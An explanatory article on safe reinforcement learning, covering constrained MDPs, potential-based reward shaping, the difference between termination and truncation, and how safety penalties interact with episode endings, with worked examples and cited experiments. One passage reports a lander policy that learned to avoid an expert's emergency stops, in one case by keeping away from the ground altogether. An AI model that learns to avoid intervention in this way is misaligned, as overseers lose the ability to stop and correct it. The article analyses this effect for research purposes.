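# Reward shaping combined with episode termination for safe reinforcement learning

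## What is the problem, and which terms are needed to follow it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Some errors do harm, and safe reinforcement learning deals with these. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the best performance that still respects safety constraints, both in training and in later use. Two of the simplest tools are reward shaping, which in this setting means subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent does something dangerous, and episode termination, which means ending the attempt early. When designers use both, how large the penalty should be depends on what else the agent loses when the attempt ends.

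When a real robot falls while learning to walk, somebody has to attend to it, and the fall may break something. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) got a real 12-kilogram four-legged robot walking after eight minutes of training. Before that, they compared two ways of controlling it in simulation. In one, the agent sets the target angle of every joint; in the other, it only adjusts a ready-made trotting rhythm. When the task was to go as fast as possible, the agent with direct control reached 1.5 metres per second but fell several times along the way. The agent with the built-in rhythm never fell but reached only about half that speed.

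A robot can learn quickly without falling more often, though. Of the learning algorithms that Bohlinger and colleagues compared, the fastest also produced the fewest falls. Falls can also slow learning, because the robot has to reset after each one. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) report that each reset took their robot more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking.

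### States, rewards and returns

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught another four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, using a set-up with all the standard parts. The state, $s_t$, is the information about the situation at step $t$, here the tilt and velocity of the body, the angles and speeds of the joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. The action, $a_t$, is what the agent does next, here setting a target position for each of twelve joints, 20 times a second. The reward, $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, is a number the agent receives after each action. Their robot earned 1 per step while its forward speed was between the target and twice the target, earned less outside that range, and lost a little for turning. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning changes this rule.

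One attempt, from a starting position to some end, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, 100 steps take only five seconds. The discounted sum of a steady reward of 1 per step never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, however long the robot keeps walking.

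The value function is the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Reward can be high when value is low, and vice versa. A car driving towards a wall at 120 kilometres an hour may be earning a high reward for speed while the value of its state is very low. Most algorithms in this field learn an estimate of the value function alongside the policy, and much of the effect of termination comes through that estimate.

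A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Why cost stays separate from reward

A designer can write safety into the reward, as Bohlinger and colleagues partly did. Their reward for tracking a target speed subtracts ten times the square of the body's tilt in radians. If the target is 0.5 metres per second and we ignore the smaller terms for turning and energy, a robot that walks at the target speed while leaning 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) receives 0.6 for that step. A perfectly upright robot walking at 0.1 metres per second also receives 0.6, so the reward alone doesn't show which robot is closer to falling.

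The cost, $c_t$, is a second number that measures how unsafe a step was. In the simplest version, it is 1 at a violation, meaning a step at which the agent breaks a safety condition, and 0 otherwise. Keeping the cost separate from the reward takes some care because many standard tasks already mix the two. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed the constant "alive bonus" from several standard walking tasks because rewarding the agent for every step it survives puts a safety objective inside the task reward.

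The designer also has to set the penalty for unsafe behaviour before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Suppose that careful driving completes four trips an hour at 10 each, and reckless driving completes six, with one collision every two hours. Reckless driving then earns an extra 20 an hour and incurs an average of half a fine an hour, so it is more profitable than careful driving if the fine is below 40. To set the fine correctly, the designer would need to know how many trips and collisions each style of driving produces, which training is supposed to reveal. It is easier to state an acceptable number of collisions and let the algorithm adjust the fine.

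Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, add that a fixed penalty does not limit what happens during training, even if the final behaviour is safe. They acknowledge that people can also get cost functions wrong, so a separate cost might only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. However, they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular widget. This seems reasonable, though it does not help if the cost function leaves out the hazard that matters.

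The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises expected return while expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$, its budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

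A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability that an episode ends in a fall, and a limit of 0.05 allows one episode in twenty to end that way.

An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, but in a constrained MDP the optimal policy may have to be random. For example, a robot might have only two gaits, a fast one that makes it fall in 10% of episodes and a slow one that never does. If it may fall in at most 5% of episodes, it does best by choosing each gait with probability 50%.

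### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers in this field use "safe" to mean few violations during training, few violations by the finished policy, or no violations at all. A method can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a method for training walking robots, mainly addresses violations during training. It hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, average falls over a training run dropped from about 3,900 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, to 15. On a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, they dropped from 17,458 to 830. However, there were also falls earlier, while the recovery controller was being trained. If all of those are counted against one training run, the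 improvement shrinks from roughly 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the finished policy with the recovery controller switched off. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body with a less reliable recovery controller, the policy still fell about 90 times during evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. On Go1, the controller was still intervening on about 5% of steps when training ended, and the policy received less reward without it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested agents with and without a safety monitor that overrides dangerous actions. They warn that an agent trained with such a monitor always risks becoming dependent on it.

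The opposite combination is common. In simulation, a robot can fall in hundreds of thousands of training episodes, and the resulting controller may still walk very well. These falls are acceptable because they damage no hardware.

Guaranteeing that no violation ever occurs is much stronger than limiting the average number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, ranging from a limit on expected total cost to certainty of safety at every step. A robot limited to an average of 0.05 falls per episode can fall fifty times in a thousand episodes and still be within its limit. Averages can also hide how violations cluster, since an average of one per episode could mean ninety-nine episodes with none and one with a hundred. An expected-cost limit does restrict the chance of any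 violation, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of violations, but it cannot guarantee zero violations unless the limit is zero.

Daneshmand and colleagues accept that an agent with no prior knowledge of how its actions change the world cannot guarantee safety at every step while it learns, so they aim for as few falls as possible. Even training without a fall is weaker than a guarantee of safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a real robot with a separate safe policy on standby learned one gait in 45 minutes and another in 29 without falling, but it did fall, fewer than five times, on a harder two-legged balancing task. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a guarantee that runs from learning through to operation, but describes it as holding "at least with high probability". Of the three meanings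 of safety, only the strictest implies the other two, and only if it covers training as well as use.

### How an episode ends

Training software has to distinguish two endings that look identical on a video. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper on a widely used programming interface for such environments, define termination as an end that depends on the state reached, such as success or failure. No further reward follows, so the value after it is 0. Truncation is an end for an outside reason, normally a time limit. The episode could have gone on, so the future still has value and the algorithm should use its estimate of that value. If $s'$ is the last state reached, the learner moves its estimate for the state before it towards

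$$r \;\;\text{after termination,} \qquad r + \gamma V(s') \;\;\text{after truncation.}$$

Confusing termination with truncation can cause large errors in the learner's value estimates. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ and is stopped after 1,000 steps. If the software treats the time limit as a termination, the learner values the healthy robot's future at 0 instead of about 100. If the software treats a fall as a truncation, the learner may count future rewards that the fallen robot won't receive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already proposed the correction for time limits. OpenAI Gym, the interface that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate the two endings, so older results may contain these errors.

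The choice between termination and truncation can also change how carefully an agent behaves. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid crossing the line on course for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

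Ha and colleagues used both kinds of episode ending on one physical robot. When the robot was about to walk out of its training area, they stopped the episode but still counted future rewards, since the robot was upright and could have kept going. They counted no future rewards after a fall.

### Unsafe and irrecoverable states

The mistake that causes a safety violation may happen well before the violation itself. An unsafe state is one that is itself a violation, such as a car touching a pedestrian. An irrecoverable state is not yet a violation, but no sequence of actions from it can avoid one. Thomas and colleagues define irrecoverable states formally and give the example of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit them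 yet but cannot avoid doing so. At 15 metres per second, the car needs about 14 metres and can stop in time.

(Thomas and colleagues use "unsafe" for both kinds of state. The narrower use keeps them apart.)

A designer can usually list the unsafe states, but listing the irrecoverable ones requires knowing how the system moves, which Thomas and colleagues don't assume. They assume only that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within some bounded number of steps. For the car, this is at most the time it takes to stop. Their definition also assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible result. If chance affects the result, a state may be recoverable only with some probability.

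Hamilton and colleagues distinguish violations by whether the agent can recover from them. A crash is "unrecoverable" because the vehicle cannot continue, whereas a car that breaks a speed limit can slow down again. They argue that a simulation should stop at a crash because otherwise the agent also has to learn the best way to drive a wrecked car, a reason that doesn't apply to speeding.

Designers often end an episode at a measurable sign of trouble. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends an episode when the base of the robot's body is less than 60 centimetres above its lowest foot contact, or when the robot collides with itself. The stated purpose is to keep the agent from exploring states it cannot recover from.

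### Three ways to turn a cost into something the agent learns from

An agent does not learn from a cost that is only logged. The table lists three ways to make the cost affect learning, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost.

| Conversion | What the agent maximises | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cost from the reward | Expected sum of $\gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)$ | The weight $\lambda$ |
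| End the episode at a violation | Expected return up to the violation, less a termination penalty if there is one | What counts as a violation, and the size of the penalty (possibly zero) |
| Limit the total cost | Expected sum of $\gamma^t r_t$, with expected total cost at most $d$ | The budget $d$ |

Each row has named variants. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward without changing the optimal policy. An early-terminated MDP is an ordinary MDP made from a constrained one by ending the episode when the cost exceeds its limit. Many algorithms for the last row use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

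## How does a safety cost become a shaping term, and does it change the best behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" can mean adding reward terms that preserve the optimal policy or terms that can change it. Potential-based shaping preserves it because the agent gains extra reward for moving to a better state and loses that reward when it leaves, so the extra rewards cancel. A safety penalty takes reward away without returning it, so a large enough penalty makes a different policy optimal. If the dangerous behaviour earns the most reward, only a penalty can make the agent give it up.

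For example, a delivery robot stands on a straight track, 2 metres from a hazard zone, and moves 1 metre per step. It can hand over its parcel inside the hazard zone for a reward of 10, or at a safe point 4 metres from the hazard for a reward of 8. Either handover takes two steps and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the hazard zone and $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ for the safe point, so the optimal policy is to enter the hazard zone.

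### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policy alone. The designer chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is a number for every state, higher for states that look better. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

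For a safety problem, a natural potential is the distance from the hazard. If the robot starts 2 metres away, a first step out to 3 metres adds $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$ to its reward, and a first step in to 1 metre adds $0.9 \times 1 - 2 = -1.1$.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

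Each potential in the middle cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that if the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount.

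The same argument works from any state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The change is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the same.

A bad potential therefore does no lasting harm. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, however wrong the potential is. But even a good potential gives no lasting protection, because if entering the hazard zone was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards.

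Potential-based shaping can still help when the safe policy is already optimal but hard to find, for example because the agent has to fall many times before it learns which states lead to falls. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values (its estimates of $Q^*$) include the potential. A distance potential is therefore an initial guess that states far from the hazard are worth more, which experience then corrects where it is wrong.

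Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. For example, if a robot earns 1 for every step away from a hazard and loses nothing for approaching it, it can collect reward forever by walking back and forth. The proof shows only that such a task exists, so a reward that isn't potential-based may still be harmless in a particular task, as when it penalises an action that was already a poor choice.

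Researchers have tried to get the guarantee for arbitrary rewards by converting them into potentials. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a conversion in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues instead reduce the shaping reward gradually so that it no longer affects the policy by the end of training. This makes sense for a hint about how to do the task, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety penalty, because the agent would finish training on the task reward alone.

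### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

When an episode ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. This remaining potential acts as a hidden bonus or penalty for ending the episode in that state.

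This can be misleading, as in the delivery robot example. The hazard zone has a potential of 0 because its distance from the hazard is 0. The safe point has a potential of 4 unless the designer sets it to 0.

| Where the robot hands over the parcel | Return without shaping | Return with shaping, $\Phi = 4$ at the safe point | Return with shaping, $\Phi = 0$ at the safe point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
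| Safe point | 7.2 | 8.44 | 5.2 |

When the safe point has a potential of 4, the robot chooses it because ending there earns a hidden bonus of $0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$. The designer might wrongly conclude that the distance potential has made the robot safe. With a potential of 0 at the safe point, the hazard zone is better by 1.8, as it was without shaping. The bonus also does not depend on how dangerous the hazard is. If the reward for the safe handover were 4 instead of 8, the robot would enter the hazard zone even with the bonus.

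Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the leftover term and gave an example in which it changes the best behaviour. One terminal state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward for entering them is $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ had earlier suggested, does not work because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials. The potential of the final state has to be zero, but that state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

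The constant "alive bonus" in many walking tasks, which Thomas and colleagues removed from their experiments, is a hidden penalty of this kind. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a potential of $-100$ in every state produces a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ per step. In a task that never ends, this bonus would not affect the optimal policy. If a fall ends the episode at step $T$, the shaping rewards leave a term of $-100\gamma^T$, a penalty for falling that shrinks the longer the robot stays up. Setting the potential of the fallen state to zero would give the robot a reward of 100 for its last step and cancel the bonus's effect.

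Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, and assumes that the learner gives the last state a value of zero. A learner that treats the time limit as a truncation instead adds its estimate of future return from that state. Under shaping, this estimate is $V(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)$, and the $-\Phi(s_T)$ term cancels the potential left over from the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero would then introduce an error, so the designer should do so only at terminations.

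The zero rule can slow learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. If terminal potentials are zero, every finite attempt that misses the goal has the same return, whether it ended one step away or at the start. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. This is riskier when some episodes end in crashes, because if the potential measures closeness to the goal, a crash near the goal leaves a larger bonus than a crash far from it.

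### Penalties that change the best behaviour

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, which turns the reward into $r_t - \lambda c_t$. If entering the hazard zone has a cost of 1, the delivery robot's return for going there falls to $9 - 0.9\lambda$. Any charge above 2 makes the safe point better. More generally, suppose a dangerous policy has return $G_A$ and expected total cost $C_A$, and a safer one has $G_B$ and $C_B$, with returns and costs discounted in the same way. The safer policy wins when

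$$\lambda > \frac{G_A - G_B}{C_A - C_B}$$

The penalty per unit of extra danger therefore has to exceed what the agent gains from it. That gain is smaller if a violation also cuts off future reward, which affects how large a termination penalty needs to be.

A fixed charge gives no warning before the violation. Distance penalties, sometimes called barrier terms, start earlier and grow as the agent gets closer to the hazard. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used this one for a robot arm:

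$$r_{\text{dist}} = -\beta \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}[d(x_i) < d_{\min}]}{d(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

Here $d(x_i)$ is the distance from point $x_i$ on the arm's tool to the nearest obstacle, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the point is inside the safety margin $d_{\min}$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty, and $\epsilon$ keeps it finite at contact. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a point 5 centimetres from an obstacle adds a penalty of $20\beta$, and a point 1 centimetre away adds $100\beta$.

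Distance penalties also reduce the agent's reward when it is close to an obstacle but safe. The best path may then be longer than necessary, and a task that requires working near an obstacle may no longer be worth doing.

Haque and colleagues tested their full method against a version without distance-based rewards. A simulated arm had to push a moving cube and take a bar off a moving conveyor, with 100 runs of each task. With distance-based rewards, the collision rate on the cube task fell from 12% to 5% and success rose from 79% to 89%. On the bar task, the collision rate fell from 7% to 1% and success rose from 90% to 98%. In ten trials of the bar task on a real arm, collisions fell from three to one. The results are encouraging, but differences of this size are somewhat uncertain with 100 runs, and the real-arm result is very uncertain with only ten trials. The distance-based rewards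 also included a second term, which rewarded the arm for moving in directions that increase its clearance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Another method in the same comparison collided in only 3% of the cube runs but succeeded in only 5%. Haque and colleagues say it avoided collision penalties at the expense of the task, even though it also received reward for interacting with the object.

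Distance is a poor measure of danger for something like a car, where speed matters as much as position. A learned danger prediction can take both into account. The agent trains a model $\hat{p}_k(s)$ to predict the probability that a violation will follow within $k$ steps of state $s$, and subtracts the prediction from the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\, \hat{p}_k(s_{t+1})$$

Lipton and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2016, which they called "intrinsic fear". It can cover irrecoverable states that the designer could not have listed. In such a state, a good model predicts a violation with near certainty, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it takes the action that makes the violation unavoidable. However, the model must be trained on examples of violations, and its false alarms discourage safe behaviour.

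A danger prediction can also serve as a potential, which avoids the problem of false alarms changing the optimum. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, did this with rules about sequences of actions, such as a ban on moving left, right, left and right in succession. A finite automaton, which is a small set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, keeps track of how much of the forbidden sequence the agent has completed. For each automaton state $q$, the agent estimates the expected number of steps until the next violation, $\mathbb{E}[t_v(q)]$, and the potential is

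$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\mathbb{E}[t_v(q)]\,/\,t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the episode length divided by the number of violations allowed, so it is 40 steps for a 1,000-step episode with 25 violations allowed. With this baseline, a state has a potential of 0.5 if the next violation is 40 steps away on average, and 0.25 if it is 80 steps away. Quint and colleagues add the change in this potential to the cost, which raises the cost when the agent moves towards a violation and lowers it when the agent moves away. The fixed penalty for violations still determines which policy is best.

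### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tested penalties in tasks where crossing a boundary also ended the episode. In two tasks, the agent had to keep a ball close to a moving target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. The agent, trained with the DDPG algorithm, received a penalty whenever the ball or spaceship was within a set margin of the boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23 in a space about 1 unit wide, with ten random seeds for each. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and checked whether it ended in a violation.

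A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin. The best margin differed between tasks, and there was no clear trend as the margin grew. Compared with training without a penalty, the best margin improved results in the ball tasks but worsened them in the spaceship tasks, where it led to very negative returns.

Dalal and colleagues call the spaceship result surprising. The way the penalty interacts with termination may explain it. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1,000 once, but the penalty, also 1,000, appears to apply on every step inside the margin. A spaceship stuck near a wall could then lose less reward by touching the wall and ending the episode than by slowly manoeuvring away.

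Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the margin but kept the penalty fixed, at 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They also counted violations from the start of training, before the agent had a chance to learn what the penalty was for. The violations therefore do not show that the best policy under the penalty was unsafe, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence that penalties cannot make an agent safe. Their alternative, a safety layer that corrects each action before the agent takes it, had no violations in any of the four tasks, but it first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which could themselves end in violations.

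Quint and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games with penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01 per violation. The rules restricted movement, such as by banning moves in the same direction four times in a row, and were only a stand-in for real hazards. The team trained each agent for 10 million steps and then counted violations over another 100,000, with at least 15 pairs of seeds per setting.

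In Breakout, the best setting reduced violations of the same-direction rule from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, while the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, the best setting for the left-right rule reduced violations from 1.6 to 0.08 per 100 steps, but the score fell from 2,250 to 1,609. Quint and colleagues conclude that the highest penalty is generally best for reducing violations, but it was best in only four of their eight combinations of game and rule. In Breakout, the smallest non-zero penalty was best for two of the three rules. The penalized agents also received the automaton's state as an extra input, unlike the baseline agents, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

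Quint and colleagues tested a much wider range of penalties on simulated robots. HalfCheetah had a rule against rapid back-and-forth joint movements. Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, had a rule against using too much total force. All the agents in this table received the automaton state as input.

| Charge per violation | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah violations per episode | Reacher reward | Reacher violations per episode |
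|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.3 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.6 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.3 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.4 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 | −13.4 | 0.00 |

Some of the differences in the table cannot come from the penalty changing the best policy. On HalfCheetah, a penalty of 10 raised the task reward from 1,459 to 2,524. A penalty can never raise the highest achievable task reward, so the agent trained without one must have been well short of its optimum, and the penalty seems to have helped the agent learn to run.

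On Reacher, high charges also caused a learning problem. The policy trained with a charge of 10 had no measured violations, so it would still have earned about −5.3 under a charge of 1,000. The agent trained with a charge of 1,000 earned −13.4, so it failed to find a much better policy that was also safe. Quint and colleagues explain that when the penalty is large compared with the reward, the agent may settle on an overly cautious policy early and explore less. A charge that is far too high can therefore greatly reduce performance without making the agent any safer.

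On Safety Gym, the potential-based part of the cost increased the return for a given amount of cost only when the penalty was small.

### Shaping the cost in RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a more recent example of the gap between what is optimal and what an agent learns. The method trains one policy for the task and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. The backup takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. The paper tests two ways of shaping the cost on a grid of 225 cells, where a random action replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. The rule requires an agent that enters a certain kind of cell to stay there for one more step.

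Both versions use an automaton to track the rule and add the change in a potential $v$ to the cost:

$$c' = c + \gamma v(q') - v(q)$$

In automated shaping, $v$ is higher for automaton states closer to a violation. In cycle-based shaping, $v$ is the number of steps on the shortest path back to the automaton's starting state, which encourages the agent to finish any risky sequence quickly. No path leads back from a violation, so $v$ is infinite there.

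With RECREG, automated shaping made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and led to the optimal one. The difference was larger for ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty. There, automated shaping led the agent to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while cycle-based shaping improved both safety and task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli take this as a sign that fixed penalties are sensitive to small changes in the cost.

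The failure of automated shaping does not contradict the theorem. Its potential is bounded, so shaping does not change the optimal policy if the ends of episodes are handled correctly, but the agent did not learn that policy. Wiewiora's result suggests one reason. A potential acts like a set of initial value estimates, and one that gives low values to all states near a violation can keep the agent away from rewards that it could collect safely.

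The success of cycle-based shaping is harder to interpret. The theorem requires bounded potentials, so it does not apply to an infinite one. The first step into a violation incurs an infinite penalty, or a very large one if the software replaces infinity with a finite number. Cycle-based shaping therefore combines a potential for ordinary states with an enormous fixed penalty for violations, and either could explain the improvement. Repeating the experiment with the same path lengths but a small, finite value for violations would help separate their effects. The comparison also covers only one grid and one rule.

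## What does ending the episode at a violation teach the agent?

Ending an episode at a violation can punish the agent even if the designer adds no penalty, because the agent loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. But if the later rewards would have added up to a negative number, ending the episode leaves the agent with a higher total, and it may learn to cause the violation.

The target for the learner's value estimate is $r + \gamma V(s')$ when the episode continues and $r$ alone when it terminates. The difference, $\gamma V(s')$, is the discounted value of carrying on, and this is the implicit punishment for the violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 and a steady loss of 1 per step is worth −100, so termination has opposite effects on the two agents:

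| Reward per step | Target if the episode continues | Target if it terminates | Effect of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ | 1 | Loses 99 |
| −1 | $-1 - 0.99 \times 100 = -100$ | −1 | Gains 99 |

The low value of a violation then spreads to the states before it. For a robot that earns 1 per step, a state is worth 1 if the robot falls on the next step, about 10 if it falls after ten steps, and about 63 after a hundred. The agent therefore learns to avoid irrecoverable states without being given a list of them. But a fall 500 steps away lowers the value by less than 1, so termination does little to discourage actions whose harm comes much later.

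The size of the punishment also depends on what the agent has already learned. For an untrained agent whose value estimates are all close to zero, the two targets are nearly equal, so it learns little from its first falls about avoiding them.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested termination with no penalty. They fine-tuned a policy for a simulated lunar lander while a simulated expert could trigger an emergency stop, which ended the episode with a reward of zero. The policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, even though a reward of zero should have left the policy unchanged. They attribute this to the training objective, which also rewarded the agent for acting like its original policy, because a stop cut off that reward.

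They fixed this by treating each stop as a truncation with an explicit penalty of 1, which changes the target from $-1$ to $-1 + \gamma V(s')$. The agent then loses only 1 for a stop, rather than losing all its expected future reward as well.

Avoiding termination is also easier than doing the task. In one version of the lander experiment, the expert stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped kept away from the ground altogether.

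### When ending the episode pays

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if each step gives a reward of +1, and end the episode immediately if each step gives −1. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so a good score on only one of them may only reflect a bias that happens to suit it.

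This bias caused trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from examples of expert behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how an agent may stay alive instead of finishing its task if the learned reward is always positive, and tends to end the episode as soon as possible if it is always negative. Both happen because the reward after termination is implicitly zero, which is worse than continuing to collect positive rewards but better than continuing to collect negative ones.

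*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes the hidden zero explicit. The method treats a terminated agent as if it stayed forever in an absorbing state, which it cannot leave, and learns a reward $r_a$ for each step there. The return from the final step becomes

$$R_T = r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r_a = 0$, the closed formula gives the usual target after termination. For an agent that receives a reward of $-1$ per step, setting $r_a = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes ending the episode worth $-1 - 99 = -100$. This equals the value of continuing, so the agent no longer has an incentive to crash. In practice, the closed formula was much less stable than learning the value of the absorbing state step by step.

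Safety penalties can create the same incentive to crash. Many shaping terms are negative on most steps, such as penalties for energy use, distance from a goal or closeness to an obstacle. An agent that can't yet do its task accumulates these penalties and gets little reward. Dalal and colleagues' spaceship, which received a large penalty for every step near a wall, may have been in this position.

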